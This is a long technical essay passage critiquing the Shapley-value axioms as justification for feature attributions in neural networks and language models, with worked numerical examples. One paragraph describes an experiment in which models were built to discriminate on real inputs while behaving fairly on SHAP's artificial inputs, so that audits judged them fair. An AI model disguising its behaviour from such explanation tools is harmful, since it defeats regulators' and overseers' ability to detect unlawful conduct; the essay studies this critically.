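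A more serious problem is that inputs don't choose to take part, which affects the facts as well as the fairness. Towns can decide whether to join a project. Engineers can estimate what A and B would pay for a plant of their own, and the figure matters because A and B could really build one. But many combinations of inputs could never occur alone. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the other two. A model of house prices that takes a room's length, width and floor area would be like this. To find the value of length and width without area, a program has to give the model some other area. With a baseline of zero, the model has to price a room 5 metres long and 4 metres wide with a floor area of zero. No such room appeared in training, so the model's output may have little to do with how it handles real rooms, but the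 attribution still depends on that output.

The conditional game avoids impossible combinations of features by averaging over data, but it requires a model of how all the features vary together. Claims about the network then depend on assumptions about the data.

### Reasons without fairness

Defenders can answer that the origin of an axiom does not settle its worth. Probability theory is a good precedent. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat worked out how two gamblers should fairly divide the stakes if they stop a game early, and the mathematics that grew out of this question now describes radioactive decay. Economists have also used the Shapley value where the players have no claims. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) refers to work that divides income inequality among factors such as education and gender.

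This is correct, and it fully answers anyone who objects only to where the axioms came from. But physicists trust probability because its predictions match the counts they observe, not because it was fair to gamblers. Attribution also needs its own justification, as does the work on inequality.

Some defenders try to justify the axioms without appealing to fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi apply the dummy axiom to features that the model does not refer to. They treat completeness as part of the question, because they want to apportion the entire difference between the two outputs. An attribution, they write, is "a kind of forced linearization of the function", so it should preserve any linear structure the function already has. Sundararajan and colleagues defend symmetry by arguing that two variables with exactly the same role in the network should get the same attribution. These reasons apply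 even if a pixel has no claim to fair treatment, so they answer that objection.

They don't explain why these properties make an explanation good. Sundararajan and Najmi call symmetry "a natural requirement with obvious justification" without giving the justification. Making completeness part of the question defines the task, but someone who doubts that a score should be divided will also doubt that this is the right question.

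There is an actual argument for linearity, but it doesn't establish the full axiom. If a model computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ and both inputs are 1, with a baseline of zero, the obvious attributions are 3 and 2. The proportional rule also gives 3 and 2, yet it violates the axiom, which is why its attribution for "slightly bad" changed with the steepness of the added function. So a method can treat a linear model correctly without satisfying the axiom. The axiom also covers sums of nonlinear functions, which needs a separate defence.

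The merit of a property may also depend on the task. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses simple, abstract counterexamples to illustrate how the four "favourable and fair" axioms can work against a developer choosing which features a model should use.

The most practical defence of the axioms is that experiments can't separate a bad model from a bad attribution, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops. The drop may be large only because the training data contained no pictures damaged in this way. Another test draws a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside it. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the network uses the leaf to recognise the butterfly,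 the test would wrongly penalise the method for this.

This is a good reason to want criteria that don't depend on such tests, but it doesn't show that symmetry or additivity should be among them. The difficulty is smaller for functions written by hand, because the model then can't be the source of an error. Sundararajan and colleagues use such a function when they reject the plain gradient for giving x no credit for a rise in the output that x alone produced. That judgement is about explanation and doesn't rely on cost sharing, and the other axioms would need equally direct support.

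### What the axioms leave to somebody's choice

Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that even if every axiom were well justified, the axioms would govern only how a method combines the values of the subsets, not what those values are. No rule for combining values can correct a badly chosen value function. The paper concludes that the axioms behind the Shapley value provide "little theoretical justification" when the aim is to explain a model.

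This matters less for the three towns, because the value of a subset is the price of a plant. With a model, two people can defend different choices. Il Idrissi and colleagues use the function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂. The inputs are correlated, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the correlation be 0.8, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), so that the output is 5. In the conditional game, the present input provides information about the absent one. If x₁ is 1, the average value of x₂ is 0.8, so the average output is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

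| | Baseline game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input present | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only x₁ present | 1 | 2.6 |
| Only x₂ present | 2 | 6.8 |
| Both present | 5 | 5 |
| *Shapley value of x₁* | 2 | 0 |
| *Shapley value of x₂* | 3 | 4.2 |

Each pair of Shapley values satisfies all four axioms for its own game. But x₁ contributes 2 in one pair and 0 in the other, and the axioms don't determine which pair to use. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend a third value function, which also gives 2 and 3 here. They consider this answer "arguably more faithful" to the formula. Their argument is about the model, and readers can check it against the formula.

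Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar criticism of Lundberg and Lee, whose appeal to Shapley's axioms to justify SHAP did not cover the choice of the conditional game. Supporters of Shapley values also recognise how much depends on the choice of game. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends the Shapley value as a "mathematically fair and unique method" and treats setting up the game as the key step. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes new value functions to correct known faults in SHAP. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes a card on which developers would disclose the assumptions behind each set of Shapley values.

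Of the four axioms, Il Idrissi and colleagues regard only completeness as essential, since it ties the attributions to the quantity being explained. They would choose the rest of the rule for its usefulness. In one of their examples, the quantity is the variation in a model's output across the data. The model adds two inputs and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. If that correlation is 0.8, the Shapley value assigns 16 percent of the variation to the ignored input, while a proportional rule assigns it none. Someone looking for inputs that the model doesn't use has a good reason, unrelated to fairness, to prefer the proportional rule.

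### From a fair division to an adequate explanation

In early editions of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar suggested that where the law requires explanations, the Shapley value might be the only method that complies, because it has a solid theory behind it and distributes the effects fairly. He added that he was not a lawyer and that this was his intuition.

The newer edition's chapter *SHAP* contains no such legal claim. It still lists as a strength that the prediction is "fairly distributed among the feature values", but its limitations include a warning that people who receive an explanation "cannot be sure about the truthfulness of the explanation". Molnar's *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (2023) introduces the theory with a shared taxi fare and lists "No consensus on what an attribution should look like" among the limitations. Confidence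 in the theory remains common elsewhere. *shapr*, a guide to a software package by Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues, cites the view that Shapley values are the only explanation method that works for any model and has a solid theoretical foundation.

The warning about truthfulness refers to a 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues also describe. Slack's team built models that illegally discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations of features that a SHAP program feeds to a model. The resulting explanations made the models look fair. The trick doesn't break any of the axioms, because it changes only the values that go into the rule. A regulator who took a fair division among the features as proof of an adequate explanation could therefore approve a model that breaks the law.

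### Features whose owners pay

Norman (2022), in *Strategyproof Explainable AI*, considers whether firms would still want to hide features in this way if a regulator taxed them for the features they use. Algorithms in this market harm others, for instance when pricing programs learn to keep prices high, and the regulator wants the firms to cover the cost of that harm. Each firm states what a feature is worth to it, and the regulator decides which features to admit and charges for each according to its Shapley value.

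Suppose one firm wants its algorithm to use rivals' latest prices, and another wants its own to use customers' locations. Either feature alone does 6 million euros of harm, and both together do 8 million. If both are used, each firm owes 4 million. Suppose also that the first feature is worth 7 million to its firm and the second only 3 million. The second firm drops out because it would owe more than its feature is worth. The first firm then pays 6 million, which is less than its feature is worth. The second firm could get its feature admitted by claiming it was worth 5 million, but it would then pay 4 million for something worth 3 million.

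Norman applies a 2001 theorem by Moulin and Shenker. If a feature never adds more harm when others are already present, firms cannot gain by lying. Even a group of firms that coordinate their lies can't make one member better off without making another worse off. Many tax rules prevent such gains. Among those in which a feature's share never rises when others join, the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss of welfare. Some welfare is still lost in the example, where the two features together are worth 10 million and do 8 million of harm, for a net gain of 2 million, but the scheme admits only the first and gains 1 million.

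The category-mistake objection doesn't apply to this scheme. The firms have claims, someone has to cover the harm, and a firm can withdraw a feature that isn't worth the tax. The economists' reasons therefore give direct reason to think that the tax is acceptable and hard to cheat, but not that the regulator has understood the algorithms. Norman assumes that the regulator already knows how much harm each set of features does, and treats a disguise like the one Slack's team built as a false statement of what a feature is worth to the firm. But such a disguise could also distort the regulator's estimate of the harm. If that estimate comes from SHAP, which assigns a fixed amount to each feature, SHAP has already divided any joint effects among the features before the tax is applied, and the tax can be fair even if that division is wrong.

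## Symmetry and dummy when the players are pixels or tokens

When three towns share a waterworks, the players are the towns, but a photograph has no given division into players. Someone explaining a classifier's score can treat each pixel, square patch or object as a player. For a language model, the players can be tokens, words, sentences or whole sections of a prompt. The person explaining the prediction must also choose what the model receives in place of an absent player. Both choices are needed to define the value function, which determines whether two players are interchangeable and whether any player is a dummy.

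### Choosing the players

Suppose a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scores 12 when it gets the whole image and the whole question, and 0 when any part of either is missing. If the image and the question are the only two players, they are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them 6. If the question's five tokens are separate players and the image stays whole, each of the six players gets 2, so the question gets 10 in total. If the image is then cut into 15 patches, each of the 20 players gets 0.6 and the question's total drops to 3, even though the model and its score are the same in all three cases.

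Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, had to choose the players when they measured how far vision-language models answer from the text alone. One image can take up more than a thousand tokens, so they merged neighbouring patches to keep image and text in balance, and made each token of the question a player. They never removed the instruction about the answer format, so its tokens can't receive a share. They used the Shapley values to give each example a score, which is higher when the text has more influence on the answer. Regrouping the image into anywhere from 12 to about 71 patches hardly changed the ranking of the examples. This supports comparisons between examples, but provides little evidence about the share of any one patch.

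*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) studies models that go over a problem several times before answering, and uses four games. In one, the players are the question, the story, the answer options and the remaining special tokens. In another, they are the story's sentences. A group of sentences can get a large value simply because it has many members, so the paper reports averages per sentence.

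### Choosing what absence means

As a formula, the value of a subset S in the baseline game is

v(S) = f(z), where zᵢ = xᵢ if i is in S, and zᵢ = x′ᵢ if it is not

In the conditional game it is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S ]

Here X is a random draw from the data, and E stands for the average over draws that agree with x on the inputs in S. An intermediate version averages the results of the baseline game over many baselines drawn from the data. The widely used program KernelSHAP uses this version in practice. Kumar and colleagues point out that its definition refers to the conditional game, but that the program fills in absent features without regard to the present ones.

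A baseline can turn an input that matters into a dummy. Suppose a program detects dark spots on skin from two pixels, each with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its score is f = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂). If the first pixel is black and the second is white, the score is 1, and the black pixel is responsible for all of it. But with a black baseline, the first pixel has the same value whether it is present or absent, so it gets 0, and the white pixel gets −1. With a white baseline, the shares are 1 and 0, and the dummy axiom holds in both games.

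A zero of this kind is sometimes desirable. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only features the applicant can change receive a share. With images, there is rarely such a clear reason to prefer one baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons of black, blurred, noisy and average images. One comparison found the all-zero baseline unreliable and average images better, and another found none of its candidates optimal. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested eleven baselines on an image classifier. Some common ones did not remove information effectively, and some moved the image much further than others did from the kind of data the classifier was trained on. A program that fills in plausible content avoids strange images,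 but makes it hard to separate the program's influence from the classifier's.

A program can delete a text token or mask it, which stops the model from using it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared masking with five alternatives on 100 yes-or-no questions about images: a padding token, an average token, and black, grey or blurred images. They removed the whole image in each of the six ways and compared the model's answers with those it gives when it receives only text. Masking came closest, with a divergence of 0.37, against 3.27 for grey. All the methods ranked the examples by reliance on text in much the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.947), but the scores themselves differed. Wrongly answered questions had an average score of +0.18 with masking and −0.15 with black patches, so the choice of method changed the sign, which is supposed to be meaningful.

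Deleting a word can also give the model information. If a prompt lists a patient's symptoms and a program deletes "fever", the model may well treat the patient as someone without a fever, rather than as someone whose temperature is unknown.

### A dummy in the model but not in the game

If a model never uses an input, switching that input between its actual and baseline values never changes the output, so the input is a dummy in the baseline game and receives zero attribution. In the conditional game, an unused input can still receive nonzero attribution because it can provide information about the other inputs.

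Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a small table of data. In almost every row x is 1, and y is 1 in half of those rows and 2 in the other half. One very rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. The model is f = y², which doesn't involve x. The input to explain is the rare row, where the output is 25.

| Inputs present | Rows that agree | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 2.5 |
| Only x | the rare row | 25 |
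| Only y | the rare row | 25 |
| Both | the rare row | 25 |

Whichever input comes first adds 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 11.25, even though the model does not use x. All four axioms hold for this game. The input x is not a dummy in the game, because adding it first raises the value from 2.5 to 25, and the two inputs are interchangeable in the game although they are not in the model.

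The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The training method sets weak coefficients to zero, and the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The seven unused features still received non-zero shares in the conditional game, but got zero in the baseline game. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical shares, because the noise made every patient's values unique and any single feature could then identify the patient. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the result then depends on how similar the values have to be.

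For photographs this difficulty is worse, since a handful of exact pixel values will usually single out one image in the data.

Symmetry can fail for the model even when the game breaks the correlations between features. *The Explanation Game*, by Merrick and Taly, describes a company that hires movers. Of every ten applicants, five are men who lift well, four are men who don't, and one is a woman who doesn't. A model scores men who lift well 1 and everyone else 0, so it treats being male and lifting well identically. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP's game gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting well. The difference arises only because nine in ten applicants are men and five in ten lift well. With just one baseline, a woman who doesn't lift well, each feature gets 0.5.

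### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Some auditors want an unused feature to receive a share. A bank's model may leave out ethnicity but use postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity in a segregated city. Adler and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, argue that one can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict it from the remaining features. Their audit alters the data just enough that nobody could predict the feature from the rest, then runs the model on the altered data. They attribute any loss of accuracy to the feature, whether it acted directly or through proxies. They do not use Shapley values, but Kumar and colleagues note that the conditional game follows the same principle.

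Suppose the bank's score is 10 for applicants from one half of the city and 0 for those from the other half. Ethnicity matches postcode for 90 percent of applicants, and each of the two ethnic groups makes up half of the applicants. For an applicant from the favoured half who belongs to its majority ethnic group, the average score is 5 with nothing known, 10 with the postcode known and 9 with only ethnicity known. The conditional game gives 3 points to postcode and 2 to ethnicity. The auditor can see from those 2 points that ethnicity predicts the score, but could not see this from the baseline game, which gives ethnicity zero.

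Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical. In their moving company example, a second model hires every man and no woman. Every good lifter among the applicants is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict the score perfectly. The conditional game therefore gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. The model discriminates only by sex, but the explanation makes it look as if it used both features equally.

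The conditional game can reveal discrimination through a proxy, but it can also make direct discrimination look milder than it is. In the bank example, a model that used ethnicity and ignored postcodes would have the same two attributions, swapped. If ethnicity and postcode matched for everyone, both models would have attributions of 2.5 for each feature, and the attributions would not show which feature the bank had used.

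Sarpong and Commey describe how much specialists disagree about this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the links between features in almost all cases, because the conditional game treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional game for risk management, because breaking the links tests a model on combinations that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. That seems correct, but it means that "dummies get zero" has no fixed meaning for an attribution. An auditor would learn more from being told separately that the model uses only the postcode and that postcode matches ethnicity 90 percent of the time than from a single share of 2 that mixes these facts.

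### Copies and splits

Kumar and colleagues found a related problem when a feature has an exact copy. Let v(A) = v(B) = 4 and v(AB) = 12, with a value of 0 for the empty set. Whichever feature comes first adds 4 and the other adds 8, so each gets 6. Now add a feature C that always equals B. In the conditional game, knowing B, C or both gives the same information, so v(C) = v(BC) = 4 and v(AC) = v(ABC) = 12.

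A adds 4 if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 8 otherwise, so its share is 4/3 + 16/3 = 6.67. B adds 4 if it comes first, 8 if it comes after A but before C, and nothing if C is already there. These cases make up 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the orders, so B gets 4/3 + 8/6 = 2.67, and C, the copy of B, gets the same. Adding the copy cuts B's share by more than half and raises A's, although the copy contains no new information.

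In the baseline game, the effect depends on how the model uses the copy. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1, the baseline is 0, and the model computes 4a + 4m + 4am, where a is the value of A and m is some combination of B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 6 | 6 | – |
| Conditional game with C | 6.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Baseline game, m = B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Baseline game, m = average of B and C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
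| Baseline game, m = larger of B and C | 6.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The last three models give identical outputs on all real data, because B and C never differ there. The baseline game distinguishes the models only by evaluating them on inputs where B and C do differ.

Cost sharing has the same problem, but the participants know how to deal with it. Suppose the owner of firm B registers a second company, C, which uses the same facilities, so that the total cost stays at 12. B and C now pay 5.33 together, whereas B alone paid 6, and A pays the difference. Because A has lost money through a manoeuvre, it can demand that companies with the same owner count as one.

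Doubling the resolution of an image turns each pixel into four pixels with nearly the same value. Pixels have nothing to lose, so no complaint can settle how many players there should be. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, and an innocent-looking feature that matches it perfectly. Two auditors of effectively the same model would report quite different shares for ethnicity if only one of them counted the second feature as a player.

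Some rules are less sensitive to splitting than others. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of zero, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. The output is 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. If x₁ is replaced by five inputs of 1 each, all six inputs are interchangeable, so baseline Shapley gives 36 to each, and the five parts of x₁ get 180 in total instead of 170. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a total of 180 whether or not it is split. If this were a bill, baseline Shapley would let five small customers save 10 by merging, at the expense of the sixth. Integrated gradients prevents that because it charges the same price for every unit. The advantage for heat maps is that a coarse map and a fine one agree, at least when the model depends only on the sum of the parts.

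### How often the conditions are met

The dummy axiom restricts an input's share only if the model doesn't use that input, and symmetry restricts two inputs' shares only if the inputs are interchangeable. The diabetes model had seven unused features because its training method removes weak ones, but training a large neural network involves no comparable step.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give a language model exactly the same internal state at the end of the prompt, meaning the list of numbers from which it predicts the next token. If the model's starting parameters are chosen randomly and it is trained in the ordinary way, the probability of a match is zero. Billions of comparisons on six models also produced no match. Deleting a token, or swapping two different tokens, therefore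 almost always changes the model's internal state. The theorem doesn't cover models with rounded parameters, and two different states could still lead to the same score for one particular word, but a token with exactly zero effect is unlikely.

Tokens that seem to contribute nothing often affect a model's performance. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that language models did consistently worse on tests of knowledge and tests with long texts when punctuation and common function words were removed. Performance fell even when GPT-4o removed only those it classified as safe to delete.

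An axiom might still be useful if many inputs came close to meeting its condition. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues counted such cases in 32 examples with 802 players in total. They called a player a near-dummy if it never changed the value by more than 5 percent of the total to be divided in any subset they tried. Five players qualified, and 22 did at a tolerance of 10 percent. They found 38 nearly interchangeable pairs at 5 percent and 239 at 10 percent. With about 25 players per example, there were at least 9,600 pairs, so fewer than 3 percent qualified even at the looser tolerance. The examples were one-sentence questions about small images, and the players were patches rather than pixels. A large photograph with a plain background should have many more near-dummy pixels.

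If a 20-token text scores 8 above the baseline and none of its tokens is an exact dummy, a method could give 0.4 to every token. This list satisfies completeness because it sums to 8, symmetry because interchangeable tokens get equal values, and dummy because there are no dummy tokens, but it doesn't distinguish between the tokens at all. The three axioms have a real effect only in combination with additivity, which allows a method to break the score into simple parts, as with "very good", where one part involved only a single word and the other treated both words alike. Most tokens are dummies in each part, even if none is a dummy in the whole model. So the case for symmetry and dummy in a large network depends on whether it makes sense to break the model up in this way.

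### Dropping symmetry

No town has a better claim than the others to join last, but there can be a factual reason to put one feature before another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) considers two features that carry the same information about the model's output. Symmetry then requires equal shares, but if one feature is known to cause the other, a reader might prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

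Their method keeps completeness, linearity and dummy. It differs from the Shapley value only in allowing the possible orders to have unequal weights. The version that favours root causes gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the rest. A version for immediate causes requires effects to come before their known causes instead. If nothing is known about causes, both versions give the ordinary Shapley value.

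In the example with the copied feature, suppose that B causes C. The permitted orders are then ABC, BAC and BCA, and C adds nothing in any of them. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B keep the shares they had before C was added. That isn't quite right if the three orders have equal weight, because B comes before A in two of them, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 5.33. The shares would stay at 6 and 6 only if the order ABC had a weight of one half.

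Frye and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but under the new method its value was the largest of any feature, at about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy. Sex predicts several of the later features, and ordinary Shapley values divide the credit for that information between sex and those features.

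Another test used two simulated sets of university admissions. In one, men and women had different admission rates only because they applied to different departments. In the other, men also benefited more often from unrecorded recommendations. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both cases, so they did not distinguish the fair data from the unfair data. With department placed before gender, gender's share vanished in the fair data but remained in the unfair data. This is a strong result for the method because the discrimination was built into the simulation, so the right answer was known.

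The approach also suits data with an order in time. For a network that detects epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, the asymmetric shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 of 178 time steps, while the ordinary shares stayed within a factor of ten over the whole second. The sum of the asymmetric shares up to any given step closely matched the accuracy of a separate network trained only on the recording up to that step. Each asymmetric share therefore has a checkable meaning, which is how much accuracy one more step adds.

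Somebody has to supply the causal order. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong order would cancel the benefit and advise users to consult an expert in the field. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for such knowledge a significant limitation. That is a fair practical warning, but equal weights aren't neutral either when one feature is known to cause another. Pixels usually have no causal order, but the steps in a model's reasoning do, because each builds on the earlier ones. *SPRM* (2026), which assigns credit to those steps, therefore gives up symmetry and admits only one order.

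### Random answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and a subset of players has no single value. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined which axioms still hold despite this randomness. In their test case, the players are a patient's symptoms, and a prompt asks the model for the likely disease. The value of a subset is the similarity between the model's answer when given only those symptoms and its answer when given the full list. They compared four methods. Two compute the Shapley value, one by generating a new answer every time the formula needs one and the other by storing one answer per subset and reusing it. The third, the sliding window, varies only a few neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeps the others present. The fourth, leave-one-out, removes a single symptom from the full list.

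| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answers | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, stored answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

They left out additivity because they never combine games.

The sliding window breaks symmetry because symptoms in the middle of the list fall into more windows than those at the ends. The published proof uses four players, a to d, where the pairs ab and bc are worth 1, all four together are worth 2, and every other subset is worth 0. Players a and c are interchangeable, but the proof gives them shares of 1/2 and 1/4. These values are wrong because the proof treats players outside each window as absent, while the method keeps them present. The correct shares are 1 and 3/4, which are still unequal, so the method does violate symmetry.

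The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker than they look. Naudot and colleagues say both guarantees apply if someone observes the condition, but they don't suggest that this is likely. Even if "cough" has no influence on the model, the program still samples one answer with "cough" in the list and another without it. If the wording differs by chance, so do the similarities, and "cough" gets a non-zero share. Storing the answers doesn't help, because the two lists are different subsets, each with its own stored answer. Averaging many answers per subset reduces the error. As with the conditional game, the axiom holds for the numbers that go into the formula but not for the model.

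Completeness fails for a different reason. With two symptoms, the formula uses the value of "fever" alone twice, once as a gain when fever arrives first and once as the starting point when cough arrives second. If the program queries the model separately for each use and gets similarities of 0.7 and 0.6, the two uses no longer cancel, and the sum of the shares is off by 0.05. Storing the first answer restores completeness and saves time, but Naudot and colleagues caution that it can also make the model seem less random to users than it is.

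## Completeness and effects that inputs have together

Nobody has to pay a model's score, so completeness needs a different defence for a prediction than for a bill.

### Reasons to divide the whole score

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a "sanity check" that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". This check is clearly useful in their example of an insurance premium. Suppose a model sets a driver's premium at 900 euros and would set it at 600 for the baseline. If the explanation attributes only 40 euros to age and 60 to address, the driver can see that 200 euros of the difference are missing and ask about them.

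But the insurer could also balance the accounts by adding a separate line for 200 euros that come from age and address in combination. Completeness rules this out because it requires every euro to be assigned to an individual input.

Il Idrissi and colleagues suspect that SHAP became popular mainly because it breaks a prediction into parts, and less because of how the Shapley value weights the subsets. They keep completeness to tie the attributions to the quantity being explained. Some tie of this kind is necessary, because doubling every Shapley value would give attributions that still satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity.

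A weaker condition would also fix the scale. It requires that when the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference in output. Completeness implies this condition, but incomplete methods can meet it too. One such method scores each word by how far the output drops when that word is deleted. In the toy program that scores "good" 2, "very" 0 and "very good" 8, this gives 8 to "good" and 6 to "very". Both numbers have a direct meaning, and the method satisfies the other three axioms. The numbers add up to 14 instead of 8 because both include the words' joint effect of 6. Apart from fixing the scale, then, completeness adds a requirement about joint effects.

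Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, make the opposite choice from Il Idrissi and colleagues. They drop completeness and dummy and keep only linearity, because they think the three together are too restrictive. They prove that any method with all three properties gives each input the model's slope for that input at some point times the distance the input has moved, plus an attribution for whatever this linear approximation misses. This remainder is small if the model is nearly linear and small changes to the model change the attributions only slightly, and all such methods then give almost the same attributions. But the upper bound on the remainder grows with the number of inputs and the curvature of the model, so for an image network it may allow very different attributions.

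Their alternative cuts the space of inputs into small blocks, treats the model as constant on each block, and adds up the attributions for the blocks. In one version, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the attribution of x₁ is the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ takes every possible value. For f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 0.2), this gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.1, although the output is only 0.2. For f = x₁, the unused input x₂ gets 0.5, which is the model's average output. Giving up both conditions therefore means that a reader can't take a non-zero attribution as a sign that the model uses the input.

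Salek and Enguehard (2025) point out in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* that completeness is also a weak check on the individual numbers. It fixes only their sum, which any method that adds up gradients along a path from baseline to input gets right automatically. Salek and Enguehard trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The output was nearly constant within each group, but integrated gradients gave some points a large positive number for one coordinate and a large negative number for the other. Other points in the same group got very different pairs with nearly the same sum.

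Salek and Enguehard compare this to a ledger that balances only because of hidden offsetting transactions. They propose that the absolute values of the attributions should also add up to the absolute change in the output. That is too strict, because inputs can really have opposite effects. If f = x₁ − x₂, the input is (3, 2) and the baseline is zero, the output is 1, but the inputs contribute 3 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 5. They also state a theorem that a path method meets their condition exactly when it follows the shortest path, as measured by the model's slopes. But every path gives 3 and −2 for this function, so the theorem can't hold in general.

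### Bricks and mortar

A network can recognise a bicycle in a photograph if any single pixel is missing, but it has much more trouble if a whole wheel is missing. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) use this example to show that the importance of a part doesn't follow from the importance of its pixels. Completeness still requires a method to divide the wheel's effect among its pixels.

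The problem is easiest to see in a product. Kumar and colleagues consider f = x₁·x₂·…·x_d, where the inputs are independent and each has an average of zero in the data. In the conditional game, the value of a subset S is

v(S) = (product of the inputs in S) × (product of the averages of the others)

Every absent input contributes a factor of zero, so v(S) is zero unless all the inputs are present. The last input added therefore contributes all of f(x) and the others contribute nothing, whatever the order. Each input comes last in 1/d of the orders, so each gets f(x)/d, regardless of its size.

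Suppose the three inputs are 10, 0.5 and 0.2. The output is 1, and each input gets a Shapley value of 1/3. Raising the first input by 0.1 increases the output by 0.01, while raising the third by 0.1 increases it by 0.5. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley values of such a model are uninformative about which change in the data would move the prediction most.

A defender could answer that equal shares reflect how necessary each input is, since changing any of the three to its average reduces the output to zero. But then the natural answer is 1 for each input. The method divides by three only so that the shares add up to the total, and replacing one input with its average never changes the output by 1/3.

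Geneticists had a similar dispute decades earlier. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argues that if the causes of an event interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event". If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. For the same reason, Lewontin thinks it absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

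Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing the variation in a population instead. Lewontin objected that this answered a different question, and that the answer depended on which genes and environments were common. Suppose one variety of a plant grows to 10 centimetres in cool plots and 20 in warm ones, and another does the reverse. If half the plots are cool, both varieties average 15 centimetres, so variety seems to have no effect. If nine in ten plots are cool, the averages are 11 and 19, although the plants react to temperature as before. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of outcomes for every combination of genes and environment.

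Part of this difficulty disappears for a neural network. Anyone with access to a model can run it on any combination of inputs, whereas nobody can raise the same person in several environments. The model's function specifies an output for every combination, as a norm of reaction does for every environment, so there is a definite answer to what the model would output without a certain word.

The argument about bricks and mortar holds even when we fully understand how the inputs combine. A builder may know exactly how the strength of a wall varies with both materials and still have no way to say how much of that strength is due to the mortar. Likewise, the formula x₁·x₂ fully describes a model that multiplies its inputs, but it doesn't assign any part of the product to x₁.

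The answer can also depend on what is common in the data, as it did with the plants. Suppose the two inputs are independent and have the values 3 and 2. If both average zero, each has a Shapley value of 3. If both average 1, the four values in the game are 1, 3, 2 and 6, and the Shapley values are 3 and 2, even though the model and the inputs are the same.

Lewontin makes an exception for causes whose effects add up. In the model 3x₁ + 2x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the shares of 3 and 2 are like counts of the bricks each man laid. His objection therefore applies only to the part of an output that the inputs produce jointly.

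Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that in a single case it makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit. A defender of equal shares can accept this, because an equal split favours neither side. But then the split avoids a choice without measuring anything, and the list adds it to the measured separate effects.

### Splitting joint effects equally

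Game theorists have a name for the amount that a group produces together. The Harsanyi dividend of a group is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S except S itself, and d(∅) = v(∅). In "very good", the dividend of "good" is 2, that of "very" is 0, and that of the pair is 8 − 2 − 0 = 6. The Shapley value gives each player its own dividend, half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of that of every trio, and so on.

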